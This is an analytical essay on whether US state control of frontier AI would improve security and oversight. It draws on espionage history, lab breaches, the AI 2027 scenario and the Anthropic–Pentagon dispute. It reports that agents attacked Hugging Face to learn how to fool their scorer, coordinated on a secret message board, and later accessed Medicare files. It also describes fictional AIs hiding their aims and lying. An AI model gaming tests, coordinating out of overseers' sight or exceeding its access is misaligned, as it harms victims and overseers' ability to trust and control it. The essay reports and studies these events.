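The Manhattan Project, the government's most famous secret project, leaked badly. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, an American who had started work there at 18, also passed on information about its design. General Groves's limits on what workers could know didn't help much, because the physicists had to understand the bomb to design it. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, and Fuchs did not confess until the following January.

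In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which handled most federal background checks at the time, revealed that hackers had stolen records on 21.5 million people. American officials blamed China. The files included forms on which people seeking clearances had listed their relatives, foreign contacts, debts and some of their medical history. AI researchers who applied for clearances would have to give the government the same kind of information, and hackers who stole it could identify which researchers were vulnerable to pressure.

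In 2013, the National Security Agency (NSA) failed to stop Edward Snowden, a contractor with a top secret clearance, from copying a huge number of its files and giving many of them to journalists.

Hacking tools are the closest precedent for model weights, since they are computer files that work for whoever has them. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools. The next year attackers used one of them in WannaCry, a fast-spreading program that disrupted British hospitals. The US government later blamed North Korea. In March 2017 WikiLeaks started publishing the CIA's hacking files, which CIA programmer Joshua Schulte had taken. An internal CIA review concluded that if the thief had given the files to a foreign government instead of publishing them, the agency might still not have known they were gone.

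These cases can't give a failure rate, because the public doesn't hear about the secrets that agencies keep, and agencies have protected far more secrets than a lab has, for far longer. But Fuchs, Hall, Snowden and Schulte all had official permission to be where they were, which suggests that vetting is the weakest part of the case for state control. A frontier model's weights are easier to protect than documents in one way, because the file is very large. Equipment that limits how much data can leave a building could stop an insider like Snowden who had passed every background check, but a private lab can install that equipment too.

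### What has gone wrong at the labs

Early in 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum at OpenAI and took details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April but did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times made the breach public in July 2024.

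The best-documented theft happened at Google. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said that Ding, a software engineer, uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to his personal cloud account over about a year, starting in May 2022. The files described the chips, networking equipment and software in Google's AI supercomputers, and did not include model weights. Prosecutors also said that while Ding was promoting his own company in China, an intern used Ding's badge to make it look as if Ding was at work.

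In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, ruling that the evidence was too weak to prove that Ding had known or intended, during the relevant period, that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison for the trade secret thefts. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported.

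The outcome weakens the Ding case as evidence of a Chinese state operation, but the case is still alarming as evidence about security. In his August ruling, the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, though at sentencing he called it systematic and brazen. If a disorganized amateur could take files from Google for a year, a trained spy with government backing could presumably take more.

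In 2026 unauthorized people also used Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organizations. Tom's Hardware linked this to information from a breach at Mercor, a company that handles data for AI developers. Nobody has reported that the intruders copied the model's weights. A national project would have outside suppliers too, and the NSA's experience with Snowden suggests that a government client doesn't always keep its contractors under control.

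As of December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that a frontier model's weights were stolen from an American lab in 2025 or 2026. Lab insiders had earlier told Harris and Harris that foreign governments were regularly stealing leading models' weights. That fits Harris and Harris's wider claim that China has penetrated the labs, but nobody has publicly confirmed the insiders' account.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak reassurance. A government that stole weights would keep quiet about it, and the lab might not notice. A lab that did notice might not have to tell the public. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires a lab to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, and the report goes to the state. KQED pointed out that labs also don't have to tell the public when they lose control of their AI agents during tests.

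The public record doesn't show whether the government or the labs are better at keeping secrets. The labs have no publicly known loss as serious as the theft of the atomic bomb design or the NSA's tools. But they have had valuable weights for only a few years, and they would probably be worse than the government at detecting a skilled theft.

### The cost in people

State control would slow down or exclude many of the people who build the models. Only US citizens can normally get a clearance. In early 2025 a top secret clearance took about eight months on average, even leaving out the slowest tenth of cases. Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. A national project that stopped work until its staff had clearances would therefore wait longer than the American lead.

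The government probably wouldn't make AI researchers wait in the normal queue for security clearances. It could move them to the front or give them temporary clearances while it finished checking them. But temporary clearances would let people see the weights before the government had done the vetting that was supposed to make the project secure.

The citizenship requirement for clearances is harder to get around. Labs don't publish their employees' nationalities, but there are figures on where AI researchers took their first degrees. MacroPolo, a research group that studied China's economy, used papers accepted at a major conference in 2022 to identify leading researchers. Of those working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degrees in China and 37% in the United States, so more than six in ten had taken them abroad. Some of these people will have become American citizens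 and can apply for clearances, though having relatives in China may slow the process. 80,000 Hours gives a more recent figure, that over half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, but this includes the many who work there.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a large fraction of the researchers at a national project would have to be Chinese nationals. To admit them, the project would have to make exceptions to its own vetting rules, but it would lose much of its talent if it kept them out. It could also give them less sensitive work, but in a small research team the sensitive work often needs the best people.

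The worry about Chinese pressure is reasonable. Harris and Harris say that the Chinese authorities use family and financial ties to turn people abroad, including American citizens, into sources. But excluding people by birthplace would have missed Hall, Snowden and Schulte, who were all born in the United States. Exclusion can also send knowledge abroad that would otherwise have stayed, because a researcher dismissed from a national project still remembers how to train the model. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, lost his American clearance in 1950 over suspected communist links. After five years of partial house arrest, he left for China, where he led the development of its ballistic missiles.

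### Evidence that would settle the question

The most direct test would be a supervised break-in. The government could hire skilled attackers to try to copy a harmless file, as large as a real model's weights, from each frontier lab and from a classified government computing centre, with the same budget and time at each site. They would try once as outsiders and once with help from a staff member posing as a traitor. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, so it should be possible to compare how the company and the government protect similar weights. The details would have to stay secret, but Congress could learn how often the attackers succeeded.

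Such a test would also help show how independent the labs' risks are. If the attackers got into every lab through the same supplier, fixing that supplier would improve security a lot and a merger would add little. If they used a different flaw at each lab, the case for a single project would be stronger. Repeating the test after the labs had received government help would be worthwhile, because a merger should be compared with well-protected labs, and the present ones may not be well protected.

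Better records of real attacks would help too. Cleared companies and universities already have to report suspicious approaches from foreigners. According to Key4biz, the Defense Department's counterintelligence agency counted about 2,900 attempts to get sensitive information or technology from them in fiscal year 2025, about 7% more than the year before. Extending that duty to every frontier lab would show whether labs with cleared staff catch more spies than labs without them. Learning much might take a few years, since a rise in reports could mean that people had become better at noticing suspicious approaches.

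American intelligence agencies could investigate whether a national project would attract more attacks. They could check whether Chinese spying on a lab increased after it took on secret defence work, and whether announcements such as the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI programme, changed what Chinese spies were told to collect. A break-in test can't answer the question, because the testers would try equally hard everywhere. The agencies may already have some of this evidence, but they are unlikely to publish it.

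The effect on staffing is the easiest part to measure. The government could offer security clearances to all the researchers at one willing lab and record how many applied, how many qualified, how long they waited and how many left.

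## Would secrecy shut out the people who check for danger?

The measures that keep spies away from a model also shut out most of the people who might notice that something is wrong with it. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that shutting them out could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting non-profit.

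### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo thinks there is a good chance that a lab will build AGI before 2030. By AGI he means AI at least as good as the best human at every mental task, a higher bar than many definitions set. He expects the lab to keep it secret for some months. In 2025 he guessed that labs typically had a new capability for three to nine months before telling the public. The leaders of an AGI project would want to wait longer, because they would fear a public backlash, rivals speeding up, or being shut down. Secrecy would also be easier than before, because AI would do much of the research and fewer employees would need to know.

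Kokotajlo argues that the lab would still tell the White House even if its executives secretly wanted power for themselves, because involving the government would protect the project from scrutiny. In his account, a president who first heard about the project from a whistleblower might close it, but one who already knew, and had agreed to help keep the technology from China, would consider the whistleblower a traitor.

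Secrecy would leave a few dozen people to work out whether the AI can be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials to read their reports and decide which warnings matter. Those executives and officials might have to choose between a powerful model and a weaker one whose reasoning people could follow, or decide whose side the AI should take if the company and the government disagreed. The White House would hesitate to bring in many outside experts, because each one might leak.

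He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned AI that this small group believes is safe. Testers can see and correct an AI's mistake when it misunderstands its instructions, but not when it has learned to hide its aims. Once people trust an AI with enough access, one such hidden failure could be catastrophic. He estimates that openness would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into looking for these problems.

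Secrecy also prevents voters from objecting to a gamble they have never heard of, and Congress from calling witnesses about it. Kokotajlo says officials hid the Manhattan Project from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. This slightly overstates the secrecy, because they told a handful of congressional leaders in 1944. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war contracts, agreed in 1943 to stop asking about the plutonium works at Hanford. He got his first full briefing on the bomb in April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president.

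But a small secret group within the Manhattan Project did get a safety question right. Some of the project's physicists feared the first test would ignite the atmosphere, did the calculations, and correctly concluded that it wouldn't. Kokotajlo expects equally grave arguments inside an AGI project, but with less calculation and more guesswork. He is probably right, because the physicists could rely on well-tested theory, and nobody has a comparable theory of how training shapes an AI's goals.

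His prediction that labs will hide their progress looks weaker. Companies need to impress investors, and the public knew about Anthropic's Mythos while only selected organizations could use it. A government-funded project wouldn't have that reason to publicize its progress, so the prediction fits a national project better than a company.

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He now believes they are already racing about as hard as they can, and that China will find out anyway. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that by July 2026 he wanted labs to be open about "everything but the model weights".

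### Secrecy in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander make the same argument in *AI 2027*, which follows a fictional lab called OpenBrain. In January 2027 the only people who know what its newest model can do are the immediate team, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials, and the Chinese spies who have been inside the company for years.

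By May, a defence contract requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to have a clearance. Most employees get one quickly. The company sidelines or fires some foreigners, some people with suspect political views, and some who sympathize with AI safety, because it fears they might talk, but one spy keeps his access. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had an agreement to test models before deployment, hears nothing, because "deployment" in the agreement meant only release outside the company.

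OpenBrain's own researchers then find signs that the AI is working against them. Their evidence is circumstantial, the Chinese are two months behind, and the company's leaders don't want to stop. In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times. Congress sends out subpoenas, and the government sets up a joint committee with the company. In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the AI, about ten human alignment researchers carry on inside the secret group, and humans lose control. In the other it votes 6–4 to slow down, and several dozen outside alignment researchers join, giving the company five times the expertise. The enlarged team catches the AI telling contradictory lies about its own research.

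These details are invented, so they can't be evidence of what clearances do to a lab. The official criteria for a clearance don't include a person's views on AI safety, for example, though a manager could keep doubters away from sensitive work without mentioning the reason. The scenario is more useful for showing where its writers think secrecy does harm. The insiders notice the danger without outside help, but then have nobody to appeal to until one of them breaks the rules. Only two changed votes separate the two endings, so even in this scenario, letting more people in doesn't guarantee a better decision.

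### How classification restricts reviewers

A clearance alone does not entitle anyone to see a secret. The executive order on classification also requires a "need to know", which means that an authorized holder of the information has decided that the person needs it for official work. Agencies divide their most sensitive work into compartments with separate access lists. Suppose a researcher in one compartment finds that a model behaves better when it can tell that it is being tested, while an engineer in another sees odd gaps in its activity logs. Each finding could have an innocent explanation, but the two together would be alarming, and the researcher and engineer might not be allowed to tell each other what they found.

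Anyone who gains access to the most closely held material signs a lifelong agreement to submit relevant writing for official review before publishing it. The reviewers are supposed to remove only secrets, but they can take months, and they review criticism as well as technical papers. Five former officials challenged the system as slow and arbitrary, and a federal appeals court rejected their case in 2021. An independent expert who accepts a clearance to inspect a model therefore gives up some freedom to talk about it afterwards, and some critics will prefer to go without one, even though they will know less about the model.

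Classification would change more for employees who want to raise the alarm. A researcher who talks to a journalist today may lose her job or face a lawsuit. If the information were classified, she could go to prison. In 2018 a court sentenced Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, to more than five years in prison for sending a news website one classified report on Russian election hacking. Courts have generally not let defendants in such cases argue that the public needed to know. California's frontier AI law protects lab employees who report catastrophic risks to state officials, but it can't authorize them to reveal classified federal information.

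The lawful way to complain is through an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. Under a 1998 law covering intelligence agencies and their contractors, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether an urgent complaint is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. But in August 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine that the inspector general had found credible. The committees received it about a month later, after it had become a public scandal. An agency might also suspend the security clearance of someone who complains. The law forbids this as retaliation, but the person can't do their job while trying to prove that the suspension was retaliatory.

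Most academics would stop checking frontier models for danger. Many universities restrict secret research on campus, and doctoral students can't build a career on results they can't publish. Foreign reviewers would need an agreement between governments. Britain has close intelligence ties with the United States, so its AI Security Institute could probably still see some models if the US government wanted it to. But a researcher in Montreal or Zurich who finds flaws in models as a hobby would lose access to them.

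The executive order forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but the people best placed to notice a breach are sworn to secrecy.

### How the public learned about the 2026 incidents

None of these restrictions applied in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Hugging Face spoke about the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until about a week after the attack, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

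| Date | Who spoke | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | Someone had attacked it |
| July 21 | OpenAI | Its own agents were responsible, which it had discovered the day before |
| July 29 | Hugging Face | A detailed account, with evidence from its systems |
| August 5 | OpenAI staff, at a security conference | The agents had used a secret message board, and the activity leading up to the attack began in May |
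| August 26 | OpenAI | A 37-page report |
| August 26 | METR and Redwood Research | A 91-page outside report on how the agents behaved |

OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report in its July 21 statement, and later announced that METR and Redwood, two non-profits that study dangerous AI behaviour, would do their own assessment. It also hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. But it disclosed some things late. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had seen warning signs weeks before the attack. Its report also left out the exact instructions it had given the agents.

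The outside investigators substantially changed the public account of the attack. They found that about 700 agents had joined it, where earlier accounts had suggested one or two, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Press accounts had described the agents as looking for the answers to their test, but the investigators found that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. A company that believed the first explanation might have locked up the answers without fixing the real problem. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a post on LessWrong, criticized OpenAI's own report for including almost none of the agents' reasoning, which the investigators had quoted at length.

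OpenAI kept a lot of control over what the outsiders could examine. In Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one of the investigators explains that the agreement covered the agents' behaviour around the attack but not OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, or its plans to fix things. Nearly all the data came from July 7 to 13. The investigators took no payment and hadn't seen OpenAI's report before it came out.

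Three people investigated for six days at OpenAI's premises, according to the report's opening, as reposted by beSpacific (2026). OpenAI could remove information, but the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They couldn't run the internal model that did about 95% of the activity because OpenAI had blocked access to it, reportedly even for its own researchers.

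Readers commenting on LessWrong's copy of the report pointed out further weaknesses. The investigators had so little time that they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to read the transcripts, and one of those models had played a small part in the attack. In one case the AI's summary played down plainly deceptive behaviour, which the investigators had disclosed in a footnote. One reader thought nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI had power over the text, while another found it much better than having only OpenAI's version.

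The second incident shows how slow a private company can be to report a problem. In August, OpenAI learned that one of its agents had gained access to files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on September 10, at least ten days and possibly nearly six weeks later. After the Hugging Face attack, it had owned up within a day, but by then the victim had already gone public. Publicity would be a natural explanation for the difference, though two cases can't prove it.

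### What classification would have changed

The government couldn't simply have classified these incidents, since OpenAI had built the models for itself. But suppose OpenAI had been developing them under a secret defence contract.

Hugging Face could still have announced the attack, because it happened on the company's own systems and the company had made no promises to the government. OpenAI would have needed official permission to admit responsibility five days later. Officials might have given permission, told Hugging Face privately, or said nothing for fear of revealing what the project's AI could do.

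Secrecy would have changed the outside investigation most. METR and Redwood published 36 days after OpenAI's admission, far sooner than a newcomer normally gets a top secret clearance, so officials would probably have turned to experts who already had clearances. Those experts could have investigated more thoroughly, with months to work, the power to demand records going back to May, and perhaps permission to run the locked model. But the public might never have read their report, and LessWrong readers could not have questioned the use of GPT-5.6 as they did.

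Secrecy would also have hurt other labs. METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A lab with cleared staff might have received a secret warning about the message board, but a startup or a university running similar agents would not have.

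In the Australian case, classification could have helped or hurt. The American and Australian governments have shared secrets for decades, so an American project could have warned Canberra the same day through existing channels. But if Australian officials had learned of the access under a secrecy agreement, they might not have been free to tell the patients.

### The case for keeping more secret

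Secrecy about AI is already common, and the labs impose much of it. In June 2024 current and former OpenAI employees asked for more openness and whistleblower protection, according to OECD's *OpenAI Employees Warn of Existential AI Risk and Demand Safety Oversight* (2024). OpenAI's exit agreements had threatened to take departing employees' shares if they criticized the company, until a public outcry that spring made it drop the threat. The model behind the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A fair comparison is therefore between a classified lab and a private one that chooses what to tell outsiders. A government could even force a lab to show inspectors more than it does now.

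Publication can also help competitors. Kokotajlo replies that China would learn little from a lab's test results and safety arguments that its spies don't already know. This reply is weaker for American rivals, which presumably spy on each other much less. If a lab announces that its new model can do a month of research unaided, every other lab and its investors learn that the goal is reachable. How much this matters depends on how hard the other labs were already trying. Publishing an argument for why a model is safe gives away much less than publishing the training method, so treating the two alike would make little sense.

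Outside reviewers are also targets for thieves. METR (2026) reported that in March 2026 an attacker stole a key it used to run public models and spent about $600,000 worth of free credits over three weeks before METR noticed. In May, hackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's systems. During the same period, METR had accidentally left some sensitive data from private models exposed to anyone who found a certain bug, though it believes no one took the data. It has since hired a head of security and walled off its public systems. These incidents are a fair argument for making reviewers meet security standards. But METR's systems held test results and access keys, so the incidents show little about whether letting outsiders study a model endangers its weights.

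Cleared inspectors could see things the public never will, including the weights, the training records and the intelligence on who is trying to steal them. A few people with that much access might do as well as a much larger group without it. If everyone worked independently, ten inspectors who each had a 10% chance of noticing a hidden flaw would find it about 65% of the time, and a thousand outsiders with a 0.1% chance each would find it about 63% of the time. But inspectors who have read the same briefings and depend on the same agency for their access are likely to miss the same things.

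### What happened when only cleared people checked

The NSA's collection of American phone records is a well-documented test of inspection by people with security clearances. After the attacks of September 2001, the agency secretly began collecting records of a large share of the country's calls, showing who called whom, when, and for how long. At first only a few members of Congress knew. In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Vice President Cheney after a briefing on the wider surveillance programme. He said he couldn't properly evaluate the programme because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and the secrecy rules kept him from consulting his staff.

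From 2006 the judges of a secret surveillance court supervised the phone records programme, hearing only the government's side and renewing their approval about every 90 days. In January 2009 the government told them that the NSA had been breaking the court's rules from the start. It had automatically checked new call records against a list of 17,835 phone numbers, of which only 1,935 had met the court's standard of suspicion. The NSA explained that nobody there had fully understood the whole system. For several months, Judge Reggie Walton made the agency get the court's approval for each search. Review by people with access to the secrets worked in this case, but only after more than two years, and only once the agency had discovered and reported its own mistake.

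Some reviewers with security clearances had wider doubts but couldn't explain them publicly. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government was secretly interpreting the law, but he wasn't allowed to describe the interpretation.

Edward Snowden's leak made the programme public in June 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog whose members have clearances, then examined the programme and published its findings the following January. The board could not identify any terrorism investigation whose outcome the phone records had concretely changed, and a majority of its members concluded that the programme was unlawful. A federal appeals court also ruled in 2015 that the law did not authorize the programme, and Congress ended the bulk collection that June.

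The board needed secret files to reach its conclusion, so the case doesn't show that outsiders would have done better on their own. But cleared judges and legislators had known about the programme for years, and it ended only after the public found out. An AI project might not have that long, so its inspectors would need the right to publish their conclusions, even if the evidence stayed secret.

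## Would state control turn the labs toward military use?

The officials running a national project would decide what its AI was for and who could inspect it. Many safety advocates expect them to choose weapons and spying. This fear of "militarization" covers three changes, any of which could happen without the others. Military customers could start setting the research goals, developers could lose the power to limit how customers use their models, and the project could begin carrying out offensive operations itself.

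If generals set the goals, a lab would probably put its best people on hacking, targeting and faster battlefield decisions. Research on detecting hidden goals in models would compete for the same chips, though the military might fund some of it because it needs AI that follows orders. Training a model to do harm could also have side effects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and the model began giving hostile answers to unrelated questions. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so openly military training might not cause it.

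Safety advocates value limits on how a model is used because its developer has tested it and knows where it fails, and because some uses, such as mass surveillance, could help a government escape its citizens' control.

Harris and Harris want a national project to include offensive operations from the start. Such operations invite retaliation and make an agreement with China less likely. They also require AI that can enter foreign networks undetected, and an AI would need much the same skills to escape its operators.

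### What Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, started using a version called Claude Gov in March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the relationship went well. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

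Anthropic was already doing military work, and its rules for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 the Pentagon rules allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, though they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be extremely serious. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing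 law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records and shopping histories on millions of people. Its analysts could never read them all, but a model could turn them into a profile of each person.

Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The two limits were only promises in a contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

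### The ultimatum and the ban

On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's account, which the government doesn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses.

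If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military, the military's partners and other agencies. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

On February 26, Amodei publicly refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but that the company could not "in good conscience" provide that access.

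At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have stopped a maker of aircraft parts from using Claude for its payroll.

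Hegseth's formal letter, which Anthropic received on March 4, was narrower and excluded the company from contracts involving national security systems. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo written three days after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the company's increasingly hostile statements to the press had raised the risk. Yet on the morning of March 4 he sent Amodei new contract language and told him, "I think we are very close here."

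The government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already on military systems. It argued instead that the company might supply a "poisoned" update.

### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on August 27. She found that the government had punished the company for publicly criticizing it, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a law about sabotage by adversaries. She rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

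The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was much more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against judicial management of how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". On September 25 they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

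Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic had "manipulated" its product by training Claude not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motives didn't matter, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority also concluded that Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it advocated AI safety, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

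| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | A procurement law from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct can be a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier have to mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

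The D.C. Circuit's ruling may worry safety advocates more than the retaliation that Lin found. Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests. If that training can count as manipulation, a lab could lose its military business over an ordinary safety measure, even if it never spoke to the press. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

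The evidence of danger was fairly weak. The majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The majority also relied on Anthropic's supposed objection to a military operation, though Lin noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that he did not object. But the D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable, and judges usually give the government a lot of latitude on national security.

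Going into December 2026, one designation still lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its contracts, while Lin's permanent injunction blocks the other, a broader ban on Anthropic's business with defence contractors. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

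### The Pentagon's case

Nobody elected Amodei, and a company that can forbid two uses this year can forbid ten next year, or change its mind under a new chief executive. Commanders plan around their equipment and can't have soldiers discovering during an attack that the software won't carry out a task. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but even an occasional call of that kind would be a serious problem in wartime.

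The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the institute argues that decisions about the conduct of war must remain with officials who answer to the president and the public. It also says that a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk, even if the vendor does not intend sabotage.

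This argument is strong on who should choose military operations, and Amodei agreed with that part. It is a weaker defence of the "all lawful uses" clause, which protects people only as well as the law does. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, told the D.C. Circuit that existing law does not adequately limit surveillance with AI. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon can rewrite that policy. Officials can also interpret the law in secret, as they did with Americans' phone records.

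The argument also doesn't justify the ban on contractors. The Pentagon could have bought a different model, and Anthropic was willing to help it switch. If the principle is that elected people should decide, Congress has a better claim than Hegseth to limit the government's use of AI to watch Americans. A statute would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, whatever Amodei or his successor thought.

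### OpenAI's deal, and talk of nationalization

Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but said it had kept its own prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons. OpenAI would run the models in the cloud with its own safety software and keep some of its cleared staff involved. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei called the reported safety arrangements "safety theater".

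After heavy criticism, OpenAI changed the agreement in early March. The new wording prohibited the intentional use of OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, and the department said its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement before using them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the company had rushed the original deal.

Anthropic had insisted on firmer promises than OpenAI did, but it couldn't enforce them once it delivered a model. OpenAI's wording relied more on existing law, but because the company runs the models itself, it might be able to detect and block a forbidden use. No outsider can say which set of protections would work better in practice, since the uses would be secret.

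Answering questions on X that weekend, Altman said it had long seemed to him that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though this didn't seem very likely on the current path. His brief reply included no plan, so it doesn't show that he advocates nationalization. But it is unusual for the head of a leading lab to suggest that his own company might be the wrong kind of organization for the job.

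A few days later Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, warned other technology executives that they were inviting nationalization if they took away white-collar jobs and also refused to help the military. Palantir depends on military customers, so it has an interest in the labs' cooperation. But his warning is relevant to people who want a national project for safety reasons, because if the government took over a lab for refusing military work, it would tell the new managers to remove the lab's limits on such work.

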